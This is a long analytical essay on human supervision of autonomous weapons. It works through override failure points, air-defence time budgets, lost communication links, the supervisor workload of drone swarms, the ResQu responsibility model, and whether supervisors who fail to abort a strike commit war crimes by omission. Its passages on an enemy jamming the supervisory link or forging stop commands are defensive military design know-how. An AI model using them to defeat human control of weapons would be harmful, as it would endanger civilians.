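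The evidence for displays that show uncertainty is mixed. West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had finished its testing and in 4.6% when it hadn't, so they used information about reliability. In the Israeli study, more detailed information removed the gap between trust in the machine and trust in human analysts. But greater trust is only an improvement if the machine is reliable, and Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A Patriot display that listed other possible identities for the track could have given the crew a reason to wait.

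The case for requiring people to give reasons before approving a strike is indirect. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the most effective designs made users think critically and verify the machine's output independently. Requiring reasons might do this if they had to rest on evidence other than that output. Otherwise people will soon paste in the same sentence every time. A crew with one minute to decide can't write anything useful, and a level 4 weapon doesn't require approval. Its supervisor could instead answer a specific question at each scheduled check, such as who is now at the southern end of the valley.

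### What a duty of attention can demand

A supervisor can reasonably be expected to arrive fit for the watch, make the scheduled checks, and keep alarms switched on. Supervisors should also say when they are losing concentration or no longer understand what the weapon is doing, and suspend the attack if what they see conflicts with the machine's readings. They can do all of this, but nobody can promise to notice every rare event for four hours, and a supervisor who misses one has not necessarily been careless. Whether a lapse is criminal also depends on the supervisor's state of mind.

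The armed force and the commanders who organise the watch have to do more. They must provide enough people for short turns, limit how many weapons each person watches, and train crews on false alarms. They must also supply working communications and the right codes, and set classification criteria that suit the actual threat. Supervisors need to be able to admit they are tired without being punished. If these conditions can't be provided, the commander should plan the attack as though nobody will be watching, with tighter limits on area, time and targets, or use a different weapon.

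The Tornado inquiry shows how much can depend on the employer. The battery's crew had one minute to act. In that time they could not narrow the computer's criteria, repair the aircraft's IFF or get their radios, which were still in the United States. They could have waited, but they had been trained to fire early.

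## Keeping the ability to intervene

An override takes five steps. Someone has to notice that an attack is going wrong, understand what is happening and decide to stop it. The command then has to reach the weapon, and the weapon has to carry it out. If each step works 95% of the time and the failures are independent, the override works only about 77% of the time.

### Where an override can fail

In the valley example, several loitering munitions are searching for rocket launchers when refugees arrive. The supervisor may be too tired to notice them, or no camera may be pointing at the southern end. A supervisor who does see people on the screen may not know whether they are refugees or a launcher's crew, or which munition is close enough to hurt them.

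Low rank can keep a supervisor from intervening in time. A junior soldier who needs permission to stop an attack may spend the remaining seconds looking for an officer. Douer and Meyer (2018, *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*) describe this as a double bind, in which an operator has a duty but lacks the authority to fulfil it.

Hills, jamming or a broken relay can block a command to stop the weapon. The weapon also has to check that the command is genuine, since otherwise the enemy could send one. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, recommends cryptographic authentication, which nuclear states already use. But authentication can also block a genuine command, for example if the crew's codes have expired.

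The last step fails if the munition is too close to its target to turn away. It can also fail if the software cancels only the current target and resumes searching for others. Engineers can reduce that risk by putting the stop command on a circuit separate from the software that selects targets. Crews can test the link and the weapon's response before a mission, but only realistic exercises test whether a supervisor will notice and understand a problem in time.

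### Ways to stop a weapon

Only an abort command lets a supervisor respond to new events. It may cancel one strike, recall the weapon or shut it down, and it requires an alert supervisor and a working communications link. A timer requires neither, but it won't stop the weapon if refugees arrive before it runs out.

Designers also have several ways to reduce the danger the weapon poses after it stops. The CCW's 1996 protocol on mines distinguishes self-destruction, in which the munition blows itself up, from self-neutralisation, in which a built-in mechanism makes it inoperable. In self-deactivation, an essential component such as a battery runs out. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 listed all three. All three can still endanger civilians. For example, a munition that destroys itself scatters fragments, and one that neutralises itself leaves explosives on the ground where people may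 find them.

A weapon can also stop by default when it loses contact. The control station sends a regular signal, and the designer decides how many in a row the weapon can miss before it breaks off its mission. Suppose the station sends one signal a second and a tenth of them are lost at random. A weapon that stops after three missed signals will stop needlessly about every 18 minutes, while one that waits for six will do so about every 13 days. In practice a hill may block every signal for a minute, so the designer would have to allow longer gaps, during which nobody can intervene.

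### How many seconds are left

At the Geneva talks, Singapore's delegate argued that people could not intervene meaningfully in air defence because threats arrive within seconds. A time budget shows when that is true.

A battery's radar detects an object 24 km away, flying straight towards the base that the battery protects. The computer takes 8 seconds to track and classify it. An interceptor needs 2 seconds to launch, flies at 600 metres a second, and must meet the object at least 3 km from the base. If the object travels at v kilometres a second, the last moment to order the launch, in seconds after detection, is

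21/v − 7

The object has 21 km to travel before it is 3 km from the base, and the interceptor needs 7 seconds to launch and reach that point. Suppose a supervisor needs 3 seconds to notice a problem, 8 to understand it, 3 to decide and 1 to send the command, or 15 seconds in all.

| Speed of the object | Reaches the base after | Time to override if the battery waits until the last moment to fire | Time to override if it fires at once but the crew can destroy the interceptor in flight |
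|---|---|---|---|
| 240 m/s (an airliner) | 100 s | 72 s | 27 s |
| 600 m/s | 40 s | 20 s | 16 s |
| 1,200 m/s | 20 s | 2.5 s | 8 s |

The override times start once the computer has classified the object. The last column assumes that the crew can destroy the interceptor up to one second before it hits.

Singapore is right about the fastest missile, which leaves too little time in either case. Against a missile travelling at 600 metres a second, a supervisor has barely enough time. However, the crew must order the first launch within 6 seconds of the classification if they want time to see whether the first interceptor has missed and then fire a second. Being able to destroy the interceptor in flight would give the supervisor 16 seconds and still leave time for the second shot.

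The objection fails for the airliner, because the supervisor has more than a minute to override if the battery holds its fire and 27 seconds if it doesn't. Most objects with people aboard are slower than the fastest missiles, so the supervisor tends to have more time in the cases where an override would save lives. The battery could therefore fire at once at very fast objects and wait before firing at slow ones. But waiting is dangerous, because a hostile aircraft may release its weapons long before it gets within 3 km. And if the battery fires immediately and nobody can destroy the interceptor after launch, the supervisor has no time to override, whatever the object's speed.

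Singapore's delegate also spoke of intervening "during the operation of the air defence system", according to the United Nations transcript. The system may operate for days, while an engagement lasts seconds. Between engagements, the crew can block fire into an air corridor before an airliner enters it, or switch the battery to manual after a false classification. They can do this even when incoming missiles are too fast for anyone to stop a particular launch.

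### When the link fails

An enemy can leave a weapon unsupervised by jamming its link to the human supervisor, and a supplier can do the same by cutting off the link. *Starlink-Beschränkung zeigt die große Bedeutung von „klassischen“ Datenlinks in der Drohnenkriegsführung* (2026), an article in the German defence publication hartpunkt, relays reports that the provider of the Starlink satellite network had denied Ukrainian forces some kinds of access, having earlier excluded Russian forces.

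If a weapon stops whenever it loses contact, jamming becomes an easy defence against it, but if it continues, nobody can correct its mistakes. The choice should depend on what the weapon was doing when the link failed. A munition that is still searching for a target should stop, because nobody has reviewed the target it will choose. The case for continuing is stronger if a person has already approved the target and the munition is seconds from hitting it.

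The German army's new loitering munitions are an example of the second kind. The German defence journalist Wiegold (2026) explains in his article *Bundestags-Studie zu autonomen Waffen* that a person currently monitors how the munitions find and are assigned targets, though the software does much of this and the operator only confirms it. If jamming then breaks the link, the munition can fly its final approach by itself.

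Wiegold also quotes the section on lost links from *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a study by the German parliament's research service. The study reports demands that a weapon without a link should attack only a specific target that people identified beforehand, within a very small area and a very short time. It should then deactivate itself or return to base, and its behaviour should remain predictable if a sensor fails. According to the study, partly autonomous weapons that lose contact usually crash or destroy themselves, depending on their programming.

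Under the definition that governments adopted in September, a weapon that can attack only a target its users have picked out is not an autonomous weapon. To meet the demand for a specific target, an autonomous weapon would therefore have to stop choosing targets as soon as it lost contact. The study's closing passage on lost links is more permissive. According to that passage, use without continuous supervision is conceivable if the weapon's options are limited in time and space, if people can predict with sufficient certainty what will happen in the area, and if they can establish beforehand that the attack will probably comply with IHL.

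Frank Sauer of the Bundeswehr University Munich concludes from the study that the German munitions pose no control problem when soldiers use them correctly. This is plausible for the last half-minute of flight towards an approved target. If civilians enter an area once every two hours on average, the chance of any arriving in that half-minute is about 0.4%. But the argument holds only if the operator judged the target properly before the link failed, and quickly pressing a confirmation button may not count as proper judgment.

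Limits that people set in advance still work without a communications link. Amir (2026) reports in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that a NATO-backed Swedish drone that picked and struck its own target relied on a map that people had drawn. Such a map can keep a drone out of a village even if nobody can contact the drone, provided it can still determine its position.

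### One supervisor and many weapons

A supervisor who can stop one weapon in time may be unable to stop ten. If n weapons each raise a alerts an hour, and each alert takes s seconds to deal with, the alerts take up this share of the supervisor's time:

n·a·s / 3600

Handling alerts must take less than 100% of a supervisor's time, or unanswered alerts will pile up. If each weapon sends three alerts an hour and each alert takes 90 seconds to handle, every weapon takes up 7.5% of the supervisor's time, so one supervisor can oversee at most thirteen weapons.

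Thirteen is still far too many, because alerts don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random, the average wait before the supervisor can start on an alert is w·s / 2(1 − w), a standard result from queueing theory, where w is the share of time from the formula.

| Weapons | Share of the supervisor's time | Average wait over a long watch |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22.5% | 13 seconds |
| 6 | 45% | 37 seconds |
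| 10 | 75% | 2 minutes 15 seconds |
| 13 | 97.5% | 29 minutes |
| 14 | 105% | Grows without limit |

An override that starts 29 minutes late is useless. The commander should therefore decide how long an alert can safely wait and use that limit to work out how many weapons one person can watch. If the limit is 40 seconds, one person can watch six weapons.

In a swarm, a group of drones that coordinate with one another, alerts are even less evenly spread. If ten drones detect the same refugees at once, the supervisor gets ten alerts together, and the last must wait thirteen and a half minutes. The obvious remedy is a single command that suspends the whole swarm, but some drones may not receive it. Each drone should therefore report that it has stopped, and the display should show the supervisor which have not.

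A command that reaches every drone is also a weakness if an enemy gets hold of it. Torges recommends limiting how much of a force any one point in the command network can reach, and proposes requiring more than one party to commit the force. These safeguards make most sense for orders to attack. It should be easier to stop a swarm than to start one, so an army could require two people to launch it but let either of them suspend it. Air defence is a difficult exception, because a forged command to stop would let incoming missiles through.

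Forces may already have used swarms without this kind of supervision. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack about two years earlier near Bakhmut, Ukraine, in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets, and that "we just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area. If the swarm worked that way, protecting any civilians there depended almost entirely on whoever chose the area.

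### How much the supervisor contributes

A supervisor with enough time and a working link may still have little effect on what the weapon does. Douer and Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, developed a way to measure that effect, the Responsibility Quantification model, or ResQu. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If an outcome can turn out in several ways with probabilities p, its entropy is

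H = −Σ p log₂ p

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. Let Y be the machine's classification of an object as a target or not, and let Z be whether the weapon attacks it. The human share of causal responsibility is then

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty about the attack that remains once the machine's classification is known. In the model, only the human can account for this uncertainty.

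Suppose the machine classifies half of all objects as targets. A supervisor who always accepts its classification has a share of 0%. Reversing one classification in 100 at random gives the supervisor a share of 8%, and reversing one in 20 gives 29%. A supervisor who ignores the machine and tosses a coin has a share of 100%. The share measures only the supervisor's influence, so a high share is not evidence of good judgement.

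In the paper's main numerical example, a fifth of the objects are real targets, and the human and the machine use the same values for right and wrong decisions. Each uses different evidence and has its own sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from other objects. The human share falls below 20% once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the human, and is close to 0 once the machine is more than three times as sensitive.

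This happens even though the model gives the human the final word on every attack. A sensible person who knows that the machine is usually right, and whose own view is much less clear, will rarely have strong enough evidence to overrule it, so the machine's classification settles nearly every case. At an earlier session in Geneva, an American delegation made the related point that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve strikes exercises "little, if any, judgment" (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*).

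The supervisor contributes more when they have information the machine lacks, such as a phone call from a village. Different priorities also increase the supervisor's contribution. In another of Douer and Meyer's calculations, the machine is three times as sensitive as the human, but their attack thresholds differ by a factor of more than ten. The human share is then 40–50%, compared with less than 10% when the thresholds are similar. A supervisor who gives more weight to civilian lives than the weapon's designers did has good reason to overrule the weapon more often.

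The model ignores time, so a weapon that needs approval can get the same score as one that attacks unless someone stops it. The score therefore omits the main danger of the second kind, that the supervisor may be distracted. The score is also an average over many decisions, so a supervisor who reverses one classification in 1,000 has a share of about 1%, even if that reversal saves an airliner.

A court would care more about the particular strike. Douer and Meyer describe another model, for single events, that sets a person's responsibility at 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would have made that person's action decisive. If a working abort button would have stopped the strike, N is 0 and the supervisor's responsibility is 1. The same supervisor could also correctly have a ResQu score close to 0, because that score describes the job as a whole rather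 than a single strike.

### The experiments

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on 60 students. The students played factory inspectors who had to judge from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. A red or green signal showed a classification system's verdict. Each student judged 100 items with a weak system and 100 with a strong one. The researchers made the students themselves weak or strong judges by varying how much the lengths of good and defective items overlapped.

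| Student's sensitivity | System's sensitivity | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 69% | 77% |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |

Three of the four predictions were fairly close. But weak judges with a strong system contributed almost four times as much as they should have, because they overestimated their own ability. A second experiment repeated that condition with 30 students, whose share was 43%. It also tested a strong system whose threshold was very different from the students' own. There, the model predicted that the students' share would be 73%, and it was 85%.

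Across all six conditions, the correlation between predicted and measured shares was 0.98. The model put the conditions in nearly the right order, but a correlation can be very high even when some predictions are far too low, as two of these were.

The weak judges' input made decisions less accurate. Together with the strong system, they reached a sensitivity of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the system alone. With a neutral threshold, that would mean about 159 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, compared with 125 if the judges had copied the system's signal every time.

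These results seem to contradict the evidence that people trust machines too much, but the conditions were different. The students had to judge every item, found out immediately whether they were right, and saw the strong system get about one in eight items wrong. Someone supervising a weapon may see no mistakes for months and can let it attack by doing nothing. The experiments therefore suggest that people interfere too much when they are active and overconfident, but they are weaker evidence that supervisors of weapons will do so.

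### When stopping makes matters worse

An override can also do harm when the supervisor has judged the target correctly. A munition that breaks off its dive still has to come down somewhere, and if the crew destroy an interceptor over a town, debris falls on the town. Stopping an air-defence weapon by mistake may lead to the deaths of the people it was protecting.

One way to think about an uncertain case is to compare the two possible mistakes. Let C be the harm from a wrongful strike and M the harm from wrongly stopping a good one. Stopping does less harm on average if the chance that the strike is wrong is greater than

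M / (M + C)

In the valley, pausing needlessly might be a twentieth as bad as hitting the refugees, so the supervisor should suspend the attack once there seems to be about a 5% chance that the target is the refugees. If both mistakes are equally bad, as they might be in missile defence, the threshold is 50%. This calculation can help a commander write orders, but it can't replace the law. Once it is apparent that a target is civilian, the attack must stop, whatever the military benefit.

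Public guidance deals more with whether people can override a weapon than with when they should. The ICRC's delegate told the Geneva Group that the proposed measures on limiting and deactivating weapons required users to be able to do these things, but not necessarily to do them each time. The American directive sometimes requires a weapon to request further input from its operator, but other instructions determine how the operator should respond. Firlej and Taeihagh point out that some of these instructions, such as rules of engagement, are classified and may describe operators' tasks in more detail.

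A commander can still give the crew in the valley a usable order that lets any of them suspend all the munitions without asking if they see people on foot near a possible target or no longer understand what a munition is doing. They then call the commander, who alone may restart the attack. An air-defence crew needs a narrower order. Their commander might tell them to hold fire on any slow object following an airline route, but not to interfere with the weapon when an object is moving at 1,200 metres a second.

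## When failing to stop a weapon is a war crime

A supervisor who sees a bus full of civilians in a weapon's path and doesn't use the abort command has broken the duty to stop an unlawful attack, but has not necessarily committed a war crime. The treaties define the war crimes of unlawful attack as actions. Article 85(3) of Additional Protocol I covers "making" civilians the object of attack and "launching" attacks that cause them excessive harm. The Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court (ICC), covers "directing" attacks against civilians and "launching" disproportionate ones. A supervisor who only watched has not clearly done any of these things.

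Prosecutors can't avoid the problem by charging the supervisor with a breach of Article 57. Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute, points out in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* that neither treaty makes neglecting precautions a crime. The lawyer Knut Dörmann, whom Bo cites in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), thinks that failing to suspend an unlawful attack is a war crime under the Rome Statute only if it is evidence of an intent to attack civilians.

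### Whose act a strike is

One way to identify an attacker is to treat the weapon itself as the attacker. Gabriel Hallevy, a criminal lawyer, holds that any movement of a machine is an act under criminal law, whether or not anyone willed it. Paola Gaeta, a professor of international law in Geneva, rejects this view in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* (2024). On the traditional theory, an act is a bodily movement that a person wills, whereas software only carries out an algorithm that people gave it. A rival theory counts any conduct that affects society as an act, but Gaeta agrees with those who think AI systems' operations don't yet have enough social meaning to qualify.

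Gaeta concludes that whoever uses an autonomous weapon for a military attack carries out that attack, even if an algorithm identifies, selects and engages the target. She relies partly on the Elements of Crimes, which sets out what prosecutors must prove for each crime in the Rome Statute. The Elements separate the act (directing an attack) from the circumstance that makes it criminal (that the object of the attack was civilian). If a malfunction sends a munition into a bus, the user has still made an attack, just as a gunner whose shell goes astray has still fired it. The main difficulty is then proving the user's state of mind.

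This is convincing, because otherwise an army could automate its attacks and no one would count as the attacker. But it fits the operator better than the supervisor. If an operator lawfully activates a munition at noon and a bus arrives at two o'clock, the operator has already finished acting, and the supervisor may be a different soldier who never activated anything. Gaeta observes that "directing" an attack seems to include every step in deciding on it, while "launching" or "making" one seems limited to the actual use of force. A supervisor who keeps confirming that the munition should continue might therefore be directing the attack, but it is hard to say that one who only watches is directing, launching or making it.

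### Treating a failure as an act

Bo examines this supervisor's case in *Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023). She applies the doctrine of commission by omission to both treaties. Under this doctrine, a parent who lets a child starve can be guilty of homicide.

Some crimes consist of a failure to act. Spain, for example, punishes people who fail to rescue someone in imminent danger (Srovin Coralli, 2022, *A Word on Criminal Omission and its Prominence in International Criminal Law*). Neither treaty contains such a crime for people who fail to stop a weapon, so a prosecutor has to show that doing nothing can amount to a crime such as launching an unlawful attack. Many national codes have a clause that makes this possible. Section 13 of the German Criminal Code applies to people who are legally responsible for preventing a result, if their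 failure to prevent it is equivalent to causing it by an act. The court may give them a lighter sentence.

Bo finds a similar clause in Article 86(1) of Additional Protocol I, which requires states to repress grave breaches (the most serious violations) that result from "a failure to act when under a duty to do so". The ICRC also holds that people who allow a grave breach by failing to act can be criminally liable. It gives the example of denying a prisoner of war a fair trial, which officials usually do by not holding one.

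Unlawful attacks on civilians are grave breaches if they are wilful and cause death or serious injury. This requirement of a result fits Bo's argument, because commission by omission usually concerns a failure to prevent a result. But Article 86(1) sets out what states must repress and doesn't create a court or a sentence. A supervisor's conviction would depend on national law, which in most countries accepts commission by omission. Where it doesn't, Bo notes, the outcome may depend on whether the country's constitution lets judges apply the treaty directly.

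### The rule that the Rome Statute's drafters dropped

The argument is weaker at the ICC because the Rome Statute has no general rule on omissions. Its drafters considered one but left it out. Robert Roth, a Geneva law professor, reproduces the draft in *Improper Omission* (2019). It applied to people who could have avoided the result of an offence but intentionally or knowingly failed to do so, if they already had a legal obligation to avoid it or had created the danger that led to the crime. Roth attributes its removal largely to the French delegation, which argued that French law did not recognise this form of liability. France also said that it would violate the principle of legality, under which courts may punish only conduct that was already criminal when it occurred.

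The drafters of the Rome Statute kept a rule on failures by commanders, in Article 28, but dropped the one that would have covered everyone else. A supervisor on trial could rely heavily on that decision and on the Statute's requirement that judges interpret the definitions of crimes strictly.

One reply is that the drafters left the matter for the court to develop in its case law. *Revisiting Omission Liability at the ICC* (Gurpur and Banyal, 2021) attributes this explanation to Per Saland, who chaired the working group. Roth likewise regards the removal as a missed opportunity, not a prohibition.

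Supporters also point out that the Statute refers to "conduct", which normally covers both acts and omissions. Roth adds that courts should interpret the definitions of crimes strictly, but general rules about who is responsible for them less strictly. That distinction helps less in the supervisor's case, because whether "launching" an attack can include failing to stop one looks very much like a question about the definition of a crime.

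Judges have been more receptive to liability for omissions than the drafters were. Pre-trial rulings in the ICC's Lubanga and Katanga cases implied that a person can commit a crime through an omission. The tribunals for Yugoslavia, Rwanda and Sierra Leone accepted this too, although their statutes had no clause on it. When the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić argued that only the rule on commanders covered omissions, the Yugoslavia tribunal dismissed his motion. Unlike the ICC, however, those tribunals did not have to interpret a statute whose drafters had deleted an article on omissions.

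The ICC may also draw on principles common to national legal systems. Gurpur and Banyal think this is its best option. They rely on a survey in which the legal scholar Michael Duttwiler found liability for breaching a duty to act across common law, civil law, sharia and East Asian systems, and they add six more countries. They warn that judges in the middle of a trial tend to examine whichever laws are easiest to find. The Yugoslavia tribunal looked at the law of about 20 states to decide whether duress was a defence.

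These replies show that the ICC could convict a supervisor by this route, but doing so would be new for an international criminal tribunal. Srovin Coralli knew of no judgment by such a tribunal that rested on omission alone. Roth mentions convictions after the Second World War that rested only on a breach of a duty to act, but his examples came from British military courts and the supreme court of the British occupation zone in Germany.

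Bo notes that commission by omission seems to be limited to crimes that require a result, which could exclude the Rome Statute's crime of attacking civilians because it requires no deaths. Roth rejects that limit. Until the ICC settles the question, a national court looks like the easier place to bring a case. Germany's clause on omissions, for instance, already applies to international crimes.

### Where the duty comes from

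A person can commit a crime by omission only if they had a legal duty to act. Lawyers call someone with this duty a guarantor, because they must either protect someone or control a source of danger. A supervisor's duty could come from four sources.

| Source | How it would bind a supervisor | What courts have done | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 57 | By requiring people to cancel or suspend unlawful attacks | International tribunals have based individual duties on the laws of war | It binds states first, and its wording is general |
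| Orders and regulations | By assigning the supervisor a specific task | The Yugoslavia tribunal cited Yugoslav military regulations in support of duties under IHL | They differ from one army to another |
| The supervisor's role | By putting a dangerous thing under the supervisor's control | Courts have accepted authority over people as a source | International cases have mostly concerned dangerous people, not things |
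| Having created the danger | By requiring whoever created it to prevent the harm | Roth cites a Dutch court martial of 1947 | It appeared in the draft article that the Rome conference dropped |

Bo relies mainly on Article 57. She reads its duty to suspend an attack as binding the people who carry it out, though she acknowledges that monitoring an attack may not be the same as carrying it out. Critics of the tribunals' approach object that treaty rules for states are too loosely worded to justify sending a soldier to prison. Some of the tribunals' rulings went further and required the duty to come from criminal law. Roth thinks this requirement makes no sense, because if criminal law already punished the failure, prosecutors would not need commission by omission.

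Orders supply much of the detail missing from Article 57's loose wording. For example, a watch roster identifies which soldier must watch which munition. Some lawyers dislike basing international crimes on national rules because the same failure could then be a crime in one army but not in another, and because soldiers can't be expected to know foreign regulations. But a supervisor can reasonably be expected to know their own unit's orders. The best prosecution case would use Article 57 to establish a legal duty and the orders to show who had it and what it required. Unfortunately, this makes a supervisor with vague orders harder to convict.

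The supervisor's role also supports a duty to act. In national criminal law, as Bo explains, people who control a potentially dangerous person or thing must protect others from it, and this rule covers autonomous weapons.

Being able to press the button does not by itself give a soldier this duty. Field Marshal Erhard Milch had the power to stop experiments on prisoners whom the German air force controlled, but judges at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because his duties were limited to building and delivering aircraft. Roth suspects that courts would now find this reasoning too formal, since circumstances alone can create a duty. Even so, the soldier assigned to watch a screen in the control room is a guarantor, while a technician who is there to repair it probably is not.

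### The ability to act and the causal link

The supervisor must also have been able to stop the attack. The Yugoslavia tribunal partly acquitted Zlatko Aleksovski, who was charged over the treatment of detainees, because he could only have reported the situation or resigned, and neither would have helped them. In another case, the tribunal rejected a lack of resources as an excuse, at least where the law set an absolute standard. Supervisors with poor equipment have a stronger argument, because the duty to take precautions covers only what is feasible.

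For Bo, this condition is why human control matters to criminal law. Only people who can supervise, intervene in and stop an attack can fairly be held responsible for failing to do so. If nobody has that control, she argues, nobody will be accountable for the unlawful attacks that result. She therefore wants a new treaty obligation to ensure human control. National law and rules of engagement would turn that obligation into specific duties for specific people, who would also get the means to carry them out.

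Causation is harder to establish, because the court has to compare what happened with what would have happened if the supervisor had intervened. Roth considers this the hardest part of such a case to prove. For accomplices, the tribunals have required only that the omission had a "substantial effect" on the crime, not proof that the crime would not have happened otherwise. A supervisor's prosecutor probably could not use this lower standard, because an accomplice helps someone else commit a crime. If the operator activated the munition lawfully, there is no one for the supervisor to have helped, since the munition cannot itself be a criminal. The court would then have to treat the supervisor as the main offender.

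Bo thinks causation is easier to assess for a failure to stop a weapon than for a decision to use one. She is probably right about the last step, which is whether an abort command would have worked. When a prison commander fails to give an order, judges have to guess whether the guards would have obeyed it. Engineers can check a munition's records, or send the abort command to another one in the same conditions, to find out whether it would have turned away. But they can't test what a supervisor who wasn't looking at the screen would have done if they had been.

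### A bus at the depot

Suppose an operator activates a loitering munition during an international armed conflict to search an industrial district for military supply depots. The munition selects a depot that holds tents and spare tyres, and starts its dive. Twenty seconds before impact, a bus carrying forty civilians stops at the gate. A second soldier, who is supervising the munition, has orders to abort the strike, without asking permission, if civilians come near a target. Until three seconds before impact, the abort command would send the munition into an empty reservoir. The supervisor sees the bus on the screen and understands what it is but does nothing, and thirty passengers die.

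The bus doesn't make the depot a civilian object, so the court first has to decide whether the attack had become unlawful. Killing forty civilians to destroy tents and tyres is clearly disproportionate. If the depot had held missiles that the enemy was about to fire at a city, the attack might still have been proportionate, and in that case the supervisor would have had no duty under IHL to stop it. The type of conflict also matters because, as Gaeta points out, the Rome Statute doesn't list disproportionate attacks as war crimes in civil wars.

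The supervisor had a duty to abort, because Article 57 required the cancellation of an attack that had become disproportionate and the orders gave the supervisor that task. The supervisor also had just enough time. The munition could still turn away for 17 seconds, and an override takes 15 seconds on the time budget used earlier for an air-defence crew. If the bus had appeared five seconds later, the court should probably acquit. The causal link is also clear, since an abort would have sent the munition into the reservoir.

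A national court that accepts commission by omission could therefore convict a supervisor who had the necessary state of mind. At the ICC, the prosecutor would also have to persuade the judges that doing nothing can amount to launching an attack. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) notes that the court's requirement of intent and knowledge makes conviction harder still. The operator should be acquitted if the attack was lawful given what anyone could have known when the weapon was activated.

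If the same soldier had activated the munition and then supervised it, the prosecutor could consider charging either the activation or the failure to abort. According to Roth, some lawyers in legal systems that follow German doctrine would rely on the failure to abort only if no act could support a charge, while others would choose whichever better describes the soldier's part in the crime. Here that is clearly the failure to abort, because the activation was lawful.

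### When the mistake came earlier

Now suppose the supervisor had gone to get coffee ten minutes earlier, leaving the console unattended. When the bus arrived, the supervisor was in another building and could not have stopped the weapon. It would be strange if this were a complete defence, since supervisors could then escape liability by not supervising.

The court can instead look at the moment when the supervisor left. The supervisor already had a duty to watch the munition, and could have stayed, found a replacement or suspended the attack. A duty may also arise from creating a danger. The supervisor didn't launch the munition, but may have removed the safeguard that made it acceptable to launch. Roth's account of the doctrine leaves room for such a duty, though the clearest international version of it was in the draft article on omissions, which was dropped.

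The causal link is now less certain, because the court has to ask whether a supervisor at the console would have noticed the bus in time. In the experiment with moving dots, people watching for rare targets ended up missing as many as three in four. A bus at a gate is easier to spot than a dot, and this munition had already begun its dive, so an attentive supervisor would probably have seen it, but a criminal conviction requires more than a probability. The bus was also not in sight when the supervisor left, which matters a great deal in deciding what the supervisor knew or intended.

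In another version, the supervisor is at the console but has agreed to watch ten munitions. At the alert rate assumed earlier, they take up 75% of the supervisor's time, so if the bus arrives at a random moment, the chance that the supervisor is free to deal with it is 25%. With three munitions, the chance would have been 77.5%.

| Version | Ability when the bus arrives | Earlier ability | Would a proper watch have saved the passengers? |
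|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor sees the bus and does nothing | Yes, with about two seconds to spare | Not needed | Yes |
| Supervisor has left the console | None | Could have stayed, found a replacement or suspended the attack | Probably |
| Supervisor is watching ten munitions | None if busy with another alert | Only if free to refuse some of the munitions | Depends on which alert was keeping the supervisor busy |

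The percentages alone don't prove that the seven extra munitions caused the deaths, because a supervisor overseeing three might also have been busy. Records of the alerts would be better evidence. If the supervisor was dealing with an alert from one of the extra munitions when the bus arrived, they would probably have had time to abort with a smaller workload.

Whether the supervisor was at fault depends on how they came to be supervising ten munitions. A supervisor who volunteered for all ten to impress a superior has broken a duty, much as the one who went for coffee did, but a private who objected and was ordered to proceed had no real choice. In that case, the officer who set the number is the one who could have prevented the problem.

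### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

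Supervisors of autonomous weapons could easily be blamed for other people's decisions. In the depot case, the supervisor had 17 seconds to act, while the people who bought the munition, wrote its target profile and decided how many soldiers should watch it may have had years to make their decisions. The supervisor is also the easiest person for investigators to find, because their name is on the roster.

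Bo answers this objection by arguing that supervisors should be liable only if they had a clear duty to act and were able to. This protects a supervisor whose link was jammed or who had only two seconds to act. Under this standard, convicting the supervisor who saw the bus wouldn't be scapegoating, because nobody else could have saved the passengers at that moment.

How well the answer works in other cases depends on what courts mean by ability. If a working button is enough, an exhausted supervisor with a confusing display counts as able to act. Gaeta describes an American case that shows the risk. In 2019 a Tesla running on Autopilot went through a red light in a suburb of Los Angeles and killed two people in another car. A court convicted the driver. It does not seem to have mattered that the software was driving, because the driver was supposed to stay alert. The American road safety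 regulator later found the system's safeguards inadequate, and in December 2023 it issued a recall that pressed Tesla to update its software to make sure that drivers were paying attention. An ability condition would still not have prevented the conviction, because the driver could have braked.

The legal scholars Marco Sassòli and Anne Quintin, whom Bo quotes, offer a better test. They look for the person who has "the practical possibility to take precautions" and the necessary knowledge of the risks, whatever the regulations say about authority. A supervisor meets that test only with enough time, a display that shows what is happening, and permission to act on it. A court that applied it would acquit many supervisors who had a working stop button but lacked one of these.

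But acquitting the supervisor does not make anyone else liable. Gaeta thinks that programmers generally can't commit war crimes through a weapon's failures, because they usually work in peacetime and their work has no link to a particular armed conflict. Bo disagrees, arguing that programmers keep some control over how the weapon behaves after activation. If Gaeta is right, the ability condition can protect a blameless supervisor without making the person at fault liable.

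Bo's proposed treaty could even make the problem worse if states applied it badly. She approves of Amoroso and Tamburrini's description of human control as a "responsibility attractor", meaning that it ensures someone can be held responsible. An army could technically comply with such a rule by putting a junior soldier in front of a screen with an abort button and too little time to use it.

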